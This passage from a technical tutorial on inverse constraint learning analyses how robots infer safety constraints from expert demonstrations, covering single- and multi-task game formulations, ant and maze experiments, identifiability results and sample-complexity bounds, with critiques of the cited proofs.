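The constraint update is a regression. Kim and colleagues label states from the learner's trajectories 1 and states from the expert's −1, and fit c to the labels by least squares. They tried several other losses, and this one worked best. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a variant of the method and write out the loss:

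sum over learner states of (1 − c(s))² + sum over expert states of (1 + c(s))².

If a state s appears n_L times in the learner's data and n_E times in the expert's, its share of the loss is

a constant − 2(n_L − n_E) · c(s) + (n_L + n_E) · c(s)².

The middle term is the constraint player's payoff, which is higher the more often the learner visits costly states relative to the expert. The last term is a quadratic penalty that serves as the regulariser R in FTRL. This penalty grows in proportion to the data, but the textbook regret bound relies on a regulariser that matters less as payoffs accumulate, so the bound does not automatically apply here.

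The loss is smallest at

c(s) = (n_L − n_E) / (n_L + n_E).

A state that only the learner visits gets 1, and a state that the learner and the expert visit equally often gets 0. The constraint networks of Kim and colleagues output values from 0 to 1, so they can't output the expert's label of −1. Their best possible output is 0 for every state that the expert visits at least as often as the learner.

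This ratio doesn't depend on how often the learner visits a state that the expert avoids. In the four-route game with an exploring learner, the FTRL update gave routes A, C and D costs proportional to how often the learner took them. Regression gives all three a cost of 1, so the harmless routes C and D get the same cost as the forbidden route A. A real network gives smoother outputs and trains for a limited time (250 updates on batches of 4,096 states), which probably weakens the effect but doesn't remove its cause.

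A user who needs a yes-or-no rule has to choose a threshold. Yang and Sibai chose values from 0.3 for a pendulum to 0.6 for a simple point robot and a quadrotor. With an ideal fit, a threshold of 0.6 flags states that appear at least four times as often in the learner's data as in the expert's, and a threshold of 0.3 lowers that minimum ratio to about 1.9.

### What each practical device prevents

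Kim and colleagues list several other techniques in an appendix but don't report experiments that remove them one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

The expert's cost under the current constraint sets the learner's budget. Early constraints can be nearly arbitrary, and the expert's cost under them can be so low that the policy fails to learn anything. The remedy is to add a buffer to the budget and shrink it to zero over training. The buffer starts at 20 for the velocity task and 100 for the position task, both described below. Until it reaches zero, the learner may exceed the expert's cost by the size of the buffer, which weakens the safety guarantee accordingly, so it is better to choose the final constraint from rounds after that.

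*Warm-starting by behaviour cloning.* Each round requires solving a new CRL problem, and starting from scratch every time would take a lot of interaction with the simulator. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the expert's actions, so each solve starts from competent, safe behaviour. However, a short solve may leave the policy so close to the expert that the constraint player has little difference to learn from.

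The policy receives the current value of the constraint c as an extra input, which Kim and colleagues found crucial for successful training. This is likely because the policy would otherwise have to learn where the constraint lies from penalties alone, while ICL keeps changing the constraint. They set this input to zero during cloning so that it doesn't leak information about the expert's violations.

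They apply a logarithm to the raw constraint value and report that this is important for stable training. They do not explain why, but a logarithm compresses large values, so a few extreme states would have less influence on the policy's updates.

Kim and colleagues weight every policy's data equally because this is simpler and worked well enough. The game's Lagrangian suggests weighting each policy's data by its multiplier λ instead, since λ multiplies the difference in cost between learner and expert. But if the first constraint is zero everywhere, no policy exceeds the budget and λ stays at 0, so weighting by λ would discard the data that the constraint player needs to make its first proposal. Equal weights also keep an oscillating multiplier from disturbing the constraint.

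### Choosing a constraint

Kim and colleagues do not define the validation score by which they choose the final constraint. Outside a simulation, where c* is unknown, a user has to rely on indirect measures. One option is to set aside some demonstrations before training and, for each round, to check three things:

- whether the learner earns at least the expert's reward;
- how much cost the constraint assigns to the held-out demonstrations;
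- whether the learner's policy also stays close to the expert's cost under the constraints from other rounds.

The last check detects policies that are safe only under their own constraint. In the four-route game, the policy from round 1 takes route A, which has a cost of 0 under the first constraint but 0.5 under the second.

None of these checks can detect whether a constraint forbids too much on other tasks. For example, {A} and {A, C, D} pass equally well on task 1.

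### Results on a simulated ant

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which earns reward for moving in the positive x direction. One task limits its speed to 0.75. The other requires its position to satisfy 0.5x − y ≤ 0, which keeps it on or above a sloping line that it would cross by walking straight ahead. The experts were CRL policies trained with the true constraint, and each provided 20 trajectories. The learned constraint was a linear function of speed or position, so the learner had to find little more than a speed limit or a slope.

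The table shows averages over three random seeds. The last two columns give the learner's total minus the expert's, so a positive number is good for reward and bad for cost.

| Task | Round | Constraint error | Reward gap | True cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.052 | −569.3 | −270.1 |
| Position | 10 | 0.000 | +72.1 | −133.6 |
| Velocity | 1 | 0.249 | −12.3 | +244.3 |
| Velocity | 10 | 0.006 | +46.8 | +21.6 |

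On the position task, the learner recovered the slope to three decimal places and was safer than the expert while earning more reward. On the velocity task, it found the speed limit to within 1%, but in round 10 it was still slightly less safe than the expert. The excess of 21.6 is at most about 0.02 per step, since episodes have at least 1,000 steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows some excess after finitely many rounds.

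The large loss of reward in round 1 of the position task probably comes from the policy solver, not the constraint. An exact solver would have achieved at least as much reward as the expert, no matter how bad the constraint was.

In another test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to every expert action, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for velocity and 0.5 for position. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but it earned more reward than the noisy expert and was about as safe. This fits the theorem, which does not assume an optimal expert. But the safety standard is also lower here, because any violations caused by the noise raise the constraint cost the learner is allowed.

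These tests favour the method because they limit the constraint to a straight line, which can't curve around the expert's path. This rules out most of the over-strict constraints that a flexible network could learn.

### A one-pass alternative

Chou and colleagues infer constraints without a game, using trajectories that do better than a safe demonstration and so must violate a constraint. They collect these trajectories by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from a trajectory in the set of better trajectories, picks a random direction in trajectory space, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. They then divide the state space (or a space of features) into cells and use an integer program to label each cell safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every better trajectory must pass through at least one unsafe cell.

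On task 1 of the four-route game, this makes B safe and A unsafe and leaves C and D open, so four constraints remain. The method can also find cells that all the remaining constraints mark as unsafe. It marks a cell as safe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If not, the cell is certainly unsafe. Here that is true only of A, so the method does not label C or D unsafe without evidence. In a 5-by-5 grid world, four demonstrations reduced about 33 million possible constraints to 256 when the method used them only as examples of safe cells, and to three when it also used the better trajectories.

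Chou and colleagues aim to recover the constraint itself so that they can reuse it on other tasks. They argue that an explicit unsafe region is more useful than a penalty in safety-critical settings. Under their assumptions, which include a grid aligned with the true boundary and finely sampled trajectories, every cell that the method certifies as unsafe really is unsafe. But the method does not certify every unsafe cell, so a planner that avoids only certified cells may still do harm. They also prove that the method can certify only an outer shell of the unsafe region, as thick as the distance the robot can travel in one time step. The method can attribute a bad trajectory to one state only if all the other states are known to be safe, so the unsafe state has to be one step away from a safe one.

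The method requires each task's objective, the robot's dynamics and control limits, and the start and goal. The expert must be optimal or within a known margin of optimal. Kim and colleagues say in their main text that this theory cannot handle suboptimal experts, but they overlook the known-margin case. Chou and colleagues consider the grid the largest weakness because it scales poorly to constraints with many dimensions.

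Kim and colleagues compared their method with their own adaptation of this one on the ant tasks. They considered hit-and-run sampling infeasible for trajectories of 1,000 steps in a 30-dimensional state space, so they started from a cloned policy, trained it with an entropy bonus, and kept the trajectories that earned more than the expert. They also replaced the integer program with a single run of their own least-squares regression. On position, the adapted baseline had a constraint error of 0.311 and a true cost 1,958 above the expert's. On velocity, the error was 0.246 and the excess cost was 135.

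This comparison is weak evidence of how the original method performs on the small problems it was designed for, since the adaptation has neither its sampler nor its certificates. It is more informative about the value of repeated rounds. On velocity, the baseline's error was 0.246, almost the same as the game's 0.249 after one round, and nine more rounds reduced the game's error to 0.006. This is plausibly because a learner with no speed limit runs much faster than the expert, so many different limits separate the two. Once there is a limit, the next learner runs close to it and provides data where the boundary is still uncertain.

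### Signs of trouble

*The learner stops earning reward.* If its reward stays below the expert's, the first thing to check is the policy solver. One test is to run the cloned policy under the current constraint. If it stays within budget and earns more than the trained policy, the training has failed. The budget buffer may have shrunk too fast, or λ may be so large that the cost dominates every update. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause destructively large steps. If the cloned policy is over budget, it is a poor copy of the expert or the cost estimate from the demonstrations is inaccurate.

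*The constraint flags expert states.* An ideal regression gives a positive cost only to states that the learner visits more often than the expert, so a few flagged expert states are normal. A growing cost on held-out demonstrations suggests that the network has memorised the training trajectories or that there are too few of them. The cost can also grow because the learner has become as good as the expert. Both then visit the same states, the labels of 1 and −1 cancel out, and small random differences determine the fit. Keeping the data from earlier policies helps because it preserves the evidence against behaviour that the learner has since given up.

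Yang and Sibai note that if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the constraint will forbid safe states that the controller would have visited. The same happens in ICL if the stated reward leaves out something the expert cares about, such as comfort. Checking the constraint on expert states does not reveal this problem.

*The multiplier oscillates.* Typically, the cost swings around the budget and λ follows a quarter of a cycle later. The policy that the constraint player receives then depends on when training stopped, and a policy taken at a peak in cost can look like evidence for a stricter constraint. Raising K_P is usually a better first response than raising K_I, which can remove the swings but reduce reward. If the oscillation starts only in later rounds, the scale of the constraint has probably changed and the gains no longer suit it.

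## Adding tasks: one constraint that must fit every expert

In the four-route example, task 1 cannot distinguish the correct constraint {A} from the over-strict {A, C, D}, but task 2 can, because its expert takes route C. Kim and colleagues build this comparison into the game by having the constraint player propose a single constraint for K experts, who pursue K different rewards in the same environment.

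### The game with many policy players

Write rₖ for the reward of task k, eₖ for its expert's policy and πₖ for the learner's. The multi-task game adds up the single-task Lagrangians:

max over c, min over π₁, …, π_K, max over λ₁, …, λ_K ≥ 0 of: the sum over k of J(eₖ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc).

For a fixed c, each term of the sum involves only one task, so the policy side splits into K separate CRL problems. The tasks interact only through the constraint player, whose payoff in round i is an average over tasks:

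ℓᵢ(c) = (1/KT) · the sum over k of [J(πᵢₖ, c) − J(eₖ, c)],

where πᵢₖ is the learner's policy for task k in that round. This average makes false bans expensive. If the learner sometimes explores route C on task 1, forbidding C earns the constraint player a little there. It loses more on task 2, where the expert takes C every time.

### Algorithm 3, step by step

The paper's Algorithm 3, called MT-ICL (multi-task inverse constraint learning), runs as follows:

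1. Keep only the constraints in F under which every expert is safe, meaning J(eₖ, c) ≤ 0 for every task k. Call this smaller class F̃.
2. Start with any constraint c₁ in F̃.
3. In round i, solve one CRL problem per task, with reward rₖ, constraint cᵢ and a budget of 0.
4. Choose the next constraint from F̃ by a no-regret update on the pooled data, such as FTRL with the averaged payoff above.
5. After N rounds, return the constraint that does best on validation data.

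The single-task algorithm uses the expert's own cost as the budget. A new task has no expert, so Kim and colleagues fix the budget at 0 and discard any constraint under which a demonstrating expert would exceed it. This restriction adds K linear inequalities, so F̃ is convex if F is. If costs are never negative, an expert stays within the budget only if c is 0 in every state that expert visits. A state visited by any expert therefore has zero cost in every task. A neural network trained by regression only approximates this restriction, because regression lowers its output on expert states without forcing it to 0.

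In the four-route example, the experts take B, C and D, so only the cost of A is undetermined. In round 1, no route has a cost, and the learner takes A, C and D on the three tasks. It differs from the expert only on task 1, and the FTRL update gives A a cost of 1/6, which is enough to forbid the route. This is a third of A's cost in the single-task game because two of the three tasks provide no evidence against A. From round 2, the learner matches all three experts.

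The algorithm only works as intended if step 1 doesn't exclude c*. Kim and colleagues assume that the experts' true cost is at most 0 on average over tasks, but step 1 checks each expert separately. If costs can't be negative and one expert occasionally breaks a plate, that expert's true cost is above 0, so step 1 excludes c*.

Negative costs cause a different problem. The multi-task proof drops a term on the grounds that the learner's total cost under cᵢ is no higher than the expert's, but a budget of 0 doesn't guarantee this. If the expert's total cost is −5, a learner with a total of 0 is within budget but exceeds the expert's cost by 5. Restricting costs to non-negative values, as the paper's networks do, prevents this.

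The resulting bound also applies to the excess cost averaged over tasks. If costs are non-negative and no expert breaks the true rule, the excess on each task is at least 0, so the worst task's excess is at most K times the average. With ten tasks, an average excess of 1 could mean an excess of 10 on one task and none on the other nine. A user should therefore check each task's cost as well as the mean.

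Having several tasks also allows a better validation test. A user can hold out a whole task and check whether the constraint flags its expert's states, or whether a learner under the constraint earns less than that expert. Holding out task 2, for example, would reveal the flaw in {A, C, D}. However, the held-out task can't then be used to learn the constraint.

### Why each task keeps its own multiplier

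*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning one penalty and adding it to every task's reward can fail, even when the rewards are known. In its example, an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is an even mix. On one task, both actions earn 1, and on another, the first earns 0 and the second earns 1.

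An even mix is optimal only if both actions are worth the same after the penalty. The first task therefore needs equal penalties on the two actions, while the second needs a penalty 1 larger on the second action than on the first, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

A separate multiplier λ for each task solves this case. Let the cost function c be 1 higher for the second action than for the first, and set λ to 0 on the first task and 1 on the second. Kim and colleagues say in a footnote that the impossibility result does not apply to their method because they scale the constraint differently for each task. That is correct if the experts share one rule with one budget, but the example contains two rules, a limit on each action. A third task with reward 1 for the first action and 0 for the second would need a larger penalty on the first action. No non-negative multiple of c provides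 that, so a game with a single c can't represent both limits.

The multiplier λ depends on how much reward the agent loses by following a rule, which varies by task even for a simple ban. If c(A) = 1, λ must be above 0.2 on task 1, but it can be 0 on tasks 2 and 3, where A is not the best route anyway. A planner should therefore reuse c and recompute λ for each new task.

Lindner and colleagues found that penalties inferred from demonstrations can fail to keep an agent safe. On 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, they tested three ways of inferring a penalty with inverse reinforcement learning. One averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstration, and the other two learned a shared penalty, one of them using the true task rewards. All three produced unsafe policies. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues inferred penalties from cars turning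 left and right at a junction, then applied them to a car going straight. Violations became much more frequent, which they attribute to the penalty no longer being the right size.

Yang and Sibai's multi-task problem has a single safety condition, which requires the learner's excess cost, summed over all tasks, to be at most 0. This condition needs only one multiplier, but it lets fewer violations on one task offset more on another. If the experts break 0.1 plates per session on each of two tasks, a learner could break 0.2 on one and none on the other and still meet the condition. The game of Kim and colleagues instead requires the learner to meet a separate budget on each task.

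Zhang and colleagues also combine a shared constraint with separate multipliers, one for each time step of each demonstration. Their optimality conditions require a multiplier to be 0 whenever the expert is strictly inside the allowed region, so it can be positive only at the boundary, where the constraint can hold the expert back. A demonstration that never reaches the boundary is evidence only of what the constraint allows.

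### Which constraints survive each task

The consistent set contains the candidate constraints that the demonstrations do not rule out. How fast it shrinks depends on what the learner can assume about the experts. If they are optimal, each demonstration implies that the true constraint allows the route taken and forbids every route with a higher reward. If they are only known to be safe, the learner can infer only that the route taken is allowed.

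The four-route example starts with 16 candidates:

| Task | Expert takes | Left if experts are optimal | Left if experts are only known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 4: {A}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, C, D} | 8: every set without B |
| 2 | C | 2: {A}, {A, D} | 4: nothing, {A}, {D}, {A, D} |
| 3 | D | 1: {A} | 2: nothing, {A} |

With optimal experts, three tasks identify the rule. Task 1 establishes the ban on A. The experts in Tasks 2 and 3 take the highest-reward routes, which gives no evidence of any ban but shows that C and D are allowed. Tasks 2 and 3 alone would leave four candidates, including one that forbids nothing and one that forbids B.

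If the experts are safe but not necessarily optimal, "nothing is forbidden" fits all three tasks, and no further safe demonstration could rule it out, because a careless expert might have passed up A for no reason. The game still forbids A. It chooses between the last two candidates by assuming that unexplained restraint indicates a rule. If the expert was only careless, the learner wrongly bans A. It still does at least as well as the expert on the demonstrated tasks, but it may lose reward on a new one.

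Suppose a fourth task gives the highest reward for B and its expert takes B. This removes nothing from either column, because B is already clear and the expert passed up no route with a higher reward. A hundred such tasks would remove nothing either. Adding a task never enlarges the set of candidates, and it shrinks the set only if the expert goes somewhere new or gives up reward in a way that at least one remaining candidate doesn't explain. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) therefore chooses start and goal states so that the next demonstration reduces the uncertainty about the constraint. The number of tasks needed depends on how varied they are and how exactly the user needs to know the constraint.

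In longer episodes, evidence of what is allowed can also reveal what is forbidden. Suppose the quickest way across a kitchen passes over a mat and then a wet patch, and an optimal expert walks around both. The rule must forbid the mat, the wet patch or both. If an expert on another task walks over the mat, the mat is allowed, so the rule must forbid the wet patch. The two demonstrations together establish this, even though the second expert never went near the wet patch and gave up no reward to avoid it.

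This reasoning breaks down if the tasks do not share the same rule. Suppose a fifth expert takes A because A is safe on that task. If we assume experts are optimal, no candidate remains, since task 1 requires a ban on A and task 5 rules out that ban. Under the weaker assumption, only "nothing is forbidden" remains. The user can tell from the first result that something is wrong, but could mistake the second for a real finding that everything is safe. Qadri and colleagues also prove that safe demonstrations, from any number of tasks, cannot separate failure itself from states in which failure has become unavoidable.

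### Pooling the data or combining the answers

A user with demonstrations of ten tasks could also run the single-task method ten times and combine the ten constraints. The four-route example with an exploring learner shows why this gives a worse result. As before, the learner has an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no constraint yet. Averaged over the three tasks, the visits are:

| | A | B | C | D |
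|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Experts | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Difference | +0.24 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

Only A has a positive difference, so a constraint player who sees the pooled data forbids only A, even without the restriction to F̃. The learner's exploratory visits to C on task 1 no longer lead the player to forbid C, because the expert on task 2 visits C more often than the learner does over all three tasks.

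Separate runs have no such correction. With an ideal regression, the run on task 1 forbids A, C and D, the run on task 2 forbids A, B and D, and the run on task 3 forbids A, B and C. Averaging the results gives A a cost of 1 and each other route a cost of 2/3, so a threshold of 0.5 forbids all four routes, as does taking the maximum. Taking the minimum would correctly forbid only A, but not if the learner didn't explore. On tasks 2 and 3 it would then behave exactly like the expert and learn no ban, so the minimum would lose the ban on A.

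A separately trained constraint does not record why it assigns a cost, so averaging such constraints does not distinguish routes that an expert avoided for safety from routes that the expert had no reason to take.

### The ant maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task method on a maze adapted from AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated ant robot walks to a goal. They made the walls permeable and assigned a cost of 1 to each step inside them. The reward rises as the robot approaches its goal, so a learner without information about the walls goes straight through them. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column of a 10-by-10 grid and two starting positions on the left. The experts were given the true cost and walked around the walls.

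In each round, the policy player used a planner to compute a route over the grid cells, rather than training a new policy by reinforcement learning. Controllers, each trained in advance to walk in one compass direction, then moved the robot along the route. The constraint was a deep network, although an earlier passage of the paper calls it a linear function of position, which could not represent these walls. To draw the learned walls, Kim and colleagues averaged the network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and marked the cell as a wall if the average exceeded 0.5.

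After a single round, the learner matched the experts' reward and safety across the ten tasks, and over the following rounds the learned walls came to match the true ones. The paper prints the final maps for four ways of using the demonstrations. The true maze has 36 wall cells and 64 free ones, and a cell-by-cell comparison gives these counts:

| Constraint | Free cells marked as wall | Goals marked as wall |
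|---|---|---|
| Learned from one task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Ten learned separately, averaged | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten learned separately, maximum | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| One learned jointly from ten tasks | 0 | 0 of 10 |

All four maps include every true wall cell, so they differ only in which other cells they block unnecessarily. The averaged map blocks six goals even though an expert walked to each of them. The lower part of the right-hand column suggests why. The robot can enter it only from above, so six of the ten experts have to pass through the fifth cell from the top, five through the sixth, four through the seventh, and so on down to one. The averaged map leaves the fifth and sixth cells open and blocks the ones below. A majority vote would produce this result if each network blocked the cells its own expert had not visited. The jointly trained network can leave a cell open if even one expert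 visited it.

The comparison between separate and joint training is quite strong evidence for pooling, because both used the demonstrations of all ten tasks. The comparison between one task and ten is weaker evidence, because the number of demonstrations changed along with their variety. But more demonstrations of the same route would probably not have helped much, since they would have left the same cells unvisited.

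The maze also suits the method. Its walls lie between the starting positions and the goals, so a learner seeking reward runs into them, and together the ten experts reach every cell of the goal column. The grid method of Shah and colleagues considers only tiles that no expert has visited as possible constraints, which has the same effect as pooling, but their two kinds of expert covered too little of the grid to keep the method from banning safe tiles.

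Kim and colleagues trained on all ten goals and report no results for a goal left out of training, although safe behaviour on new tasks is the main reason to learn a constraint. They also compare only one task with ten, so it is unclear whether three well-chosen goals would have been enough. And because they used a grid planner instead of training policies, the experiment gives little evidence of how the constraint would turn out if some of the ten policies were poorly trained. If such a policy entered a harmless area that no expert had visited, the constraint player might forbid that area.

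## How many tasks are enough, and which tasks to collect

Ten tasks were enough to recover the walls of the ant maze, but other problems may need more or fewer. Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a constraint learned from some tasks also works on others. The first is having enough varied experts to determine c* exactly, and the second is having enough randomly drawn tasks to make the learner safe on new tasks, on average.

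### Determining the constraint exactly

The exact condition, Lemma 3.2, is geometric. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. An occupancy measure is then a point in a space with |S||A| coordinates, one for each state-action pair. The policies whose cost under c* is exactly the budget of 0 lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane, at right angles to c*. Since d independent points determine a hyperplane in d dimensions, Kim and colleagues ask for |S||A| experts, each optimal for its task, with three properties:

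- the constraint holds every expert back, so each would earn more without it;
- every occupancy measure lies strictly inside the set of possible ones, which means that each expert takes every available action at least occasionally;
- no expert's occupancy measure is a mixture of the others'.

According to the lemma, c* is, up to scaling, the only non-zero vector at right angles to all the differences between the experts' occupancy measures. Kim and colleagues call the lemma's assumptions strong and do not prove it, and its conclusion does not follow from those assumptions.

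Every policy makes T visits per episode, so the coordinates of any occupancy measure add up to T, and the coordinates of the difference between any two add up to 0. The differences are therefore orthogonal to c*, but also to a constraint that equals 1 everywhere.

A small example shows this. A robot chooses among four routes, and a rule limits A and B together to half of all trips. We can write the rule as a cost of 1 on A and B, a cost of −1 on C and D, and a budget of 0. Suppose there are four experts:

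| Expert | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All four experts use the full budget and take every route, and none is a mixture of the others. But any cost function that doesn't distinguish A from B or C from D is orthogonal to all the differences between the experts' rows. One such function is the negative of c*, which would limit C and D instead. The fourth expert adds no information, because its row equals row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1. The negative weight means it isn't a mixture of the other three, but it is still linearly dependent on them. The lemma requires linear independence but assumes only that no expert is a mixture of the others.

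The lemma also excludes outright bans, the most common kind of rule. An expert that takes every action at least occasionally breaks any such ban, so no safe expert meets the second condition when costs are never negative and the budget is 0.

### What stays open when an episode has many steps

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the mirror image of ICL, with a known constraint and an unknown reward. They discount later steps by a factor γ and scale occupancy measures to add up to 1. A robot can only act in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there, which gives one equation per state:

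sum over a of ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ν₀(s) + γ · sum over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′),

where ν₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′.

Every policy satisfies these |S| equations, so adding η(s) − γ · E[η(next state)] to the cost, for any function η of the state, changes the total cost of every policy by the same amount. No behaviour in this environment can therefore reveal whether such a *potential-shaping* term has been added. These terms form a space with |S| dimensions, which includes the constant costs.

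On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, the lemma requires 400 independent experts, but the equations allow at most 300. The differences between those 300 are still consistent with a 101-dimensional family of costs, with 100 dimensions from shaping and one from the scale of c*. This ambiguity is harmless on new tasks in the same environment if the budget shifts along with the cost, because the same policies remain safe, but it can matter if the dynamics change.

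Restricting the class of constraints helps a great deal. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test that a user can run if the dynamics are known. The test uses one matrix that holds the features and another that holds the shaping terms and the safety costs. If the rank of the two matrices placed side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks, demonstrations can determine the reward exactly.

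The idea also applies to constraints, but the second matrix then contains only the shaping terms. If a constraint has d features and passes the test, d suitably varied experts whose behavior it restricts are enough to determine it up to scale. The features must not include a constant, because a constant is itself a shaping term. This probably helps explain why the straight-line constraints in the ant experiments were so easy to recover.

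### What the known reward adds

Lemma 3.2 uses the experts' behaviour but not their rewards, which an ICL learner also knows. In the example above, knowing the rewards makes a single task enough to identify the constraint. Expert 1 mixes A and B, so if it is optimal, A and B must have equal reward, and so must C and D. The constraint lowers the reward the expert can earn, so A and B must have higher reward than C and D. The reward therefore has the same pattern as c*.

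The same is true more generally. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an expert who takes every action and has used up one budget is optimal exactly when

r = ∇f(ρ) + a shaping term + λc*, with λ ≥ 0,

where f is a penalty that encourages randomness, such as the negative of the entropy bonus, and ∇f is its gradient. They use the equation to find r when c* is known. If r is known instead, it gives c* up to scale and shaping, from one expert, as long as λ is above 0.

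In the two-action example, the actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and the constraint limits the second action to 75% of the time. An expert with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would take the second action 88% of the time without the constraint and takes it 75% of the time with it. At 75%, the expert chooses the second action three times as often as the first, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. The actual difference is 2, and the missing 0.90 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λ. This calculation requires the expert's exact action probabilities and the weight of its entropy bonus, and a user with 20 recorded trajectories has neither.

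In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) cover outright bans, as well as budgets above 0 if the expert is deterministic. They start from the *reward advantage* of an action, which is how much more the expert would earn by taking that action once and then continuing as usual. If an action has a positive advantage but the expert never takes it, it must have a higher safety cost than what the expert does instead. If the advantage is zero or negative, the expert's behaviour can be explained without a ban, so Yue and colleagues allow the action.

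Every constraint that fits the expert in this sense is then the sum of two terms. The first penalizes actions that have a positive advantage, by amounts that the demonstrations do not determine. The second is a shaping term, which is zero for outright bans.

In the original four-route example, this rule finds the right constraint from task 1 alone, because only A has a higher reward than the expert's choice. But it would return the same constraint if the true constraint also banned C. A learner that prefers small constraints therefore needs more tasks to find missing bans, whereas the constraint game needs them mainly to remove false bans.

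### A guarantee for the average new task

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery a stronger goal than most users need, because it requires the right cost even in places where no task would lead the robot. Their statistical condition assumes instead that tasks are independent draws from some distribution, and that future tasks come from the same distribution. Theorem 3.5 states that with enough tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the constraints c₁, …, c_N has two properties on new tasks, on average:

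- the learner's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T + 3εT;
- the learner's reward falls short of the expert's by at most 2εT.

Here ε̄ is the average regret, as before, and ε is the sampling error per time step.

The reward half relies on the filter in Algorithm 3, which keeps only constraints that every demonstrating expert satisfies. If more than a fraction ε of experts would break a constraint, at least one of K random experts will probably break it, and the filter will remove it. For any constraint that passes the filter, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new experts are within budget, and on their tasks the learner gets at least as much reward as they do. On the remaining tasks it gets at most 2T less than the expert, since rewards lie between −1 and 1.

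For the safety half, the regret argument from the single-task theorem bounds the average excess cost over the K training tasks. Lemma 3.3 extends this to all tasks with Hoeffding's inequality. If K independent values lie in a range of width w, their average is off by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Kε²/w²). Multiplying by the number of candidates |F| bounds the probability that the estimate is that far off for any of them. This total is at most δ if

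K ≥ (w² / 2ε²) · ln(2|F|/δ).

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. For the safety half, the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so w is 2. For the reward half, the values are yes or no (does this expert satisfy the constraint?), so w is 1. The table shows the number of tasks for these cases and some variations:

| Case | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Reward half | 530 |
| Safety half | 2,120 |
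| Safety half, any set of walls on a 10-by-10 grid (2¹⁰⁰ candidates) | 14,601 |
| Safety half, costs between −1 and 1 | 8,478 |
| Safety half, ε = 1/300 | 1.9 million |

The number of candidates matters much less than the error ε. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 139 tasks to the safety half. With ε = 0.1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the term 3εT is 300, so in a maze like the ant's the learner could spend 300 more steps inside walls than the expert. Reducing that to 10 steps requires the 1.9 million tasks in the last row.

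The fourth row is there because Kim and colleagues define costs between −1 and 1 and state the same range for the payoffs, but such costs allow payoffs from −2 to 2. The stated range is correct for their networks, which output costs between 0 and 1.

In Lemma 3.3, ε is measured in total cost per episode, so the lemma's formula contains (2T)². In the theorem, ε is measured per step. Using the theorem's ε in the lemma's formula would multiply the number of tasks by T², which is a million for episodes of 1,000 steps.

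For the ten tasks in the maze, the formula gives ε = 1.46 even with only 1,000 candidates. This guarantees nothing, because the excess cost cannot exceed 1 per step. The good result in the maze came from features that the theorem does not use, such as the spread of the maze's goals.

### Checking the proof

The proof counts too few candidates. Lemma 3.3 scores each policy with the constraint that produced it. But the regret argument also scores that policy with other constraints, since the payoff ℓᵢ(c) applies c to the policy trained under cᵢ. Covering every pair of constraints replaces |F| with |F|² in the formula, which raises the number of tasks from 2,120 to about 3,500.

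If costs are never negative, a shorter argument avoids the pairs. With a budget of 0, the learner's cost under cᵢ is then exactly 0 on every task, so the only payoff left to estimate is the learner's excess cost under c*. Since c* is one fixed constraint, there are only 1,000 quantities to cover, and 2,120 tasks are enough. The 2εT that Kim and colleagues add for new tasks whose experts break cᵢ is also unnecessary, because the learner has a lower cost under cᵢ than the expert on those tasks. The safety bound therefore improves from ε̄T + 3εT to ε̄T + εT.

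The number of tasks needed falls much further for outright bans that every expert obeys. If the learner would break c* on more than 10% of new tasks under some constraint, the probability that it breaks c* on none of K random training tasks is below 0.9ᴷ. With 1,000 candidates, the probability that any such constraint goes undetected is below 0.05 once K reaches 94. The same calculation works for the reward half, because a constraint survives the filter only if no training expert breaks it. So 94 tasks are enough for each half, provided the game runs until the learner obeys c* on every training task. Ten tasks would guarantee only that the learner breaks c* on at most 63% of new tasks.

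More tasks also make it more likely that the filter discards c*, since it does so if even one expert breaks c*. If 1% of experts exceed the budget under c*, c* has a 90% chance of remaining after ten tasks, a 37% chance after 100, and almost no chance after 2,120. The safety argument depends on comparing the proposed constraints with c*, so it fails if c* is discarded.

If the experts are imperfect, a user could instead discard a constraint only when more than, say, 5% of them break it. This keeps c* from being discarded because of occasional mistakes but allows a larger loss of reward on new tasks.

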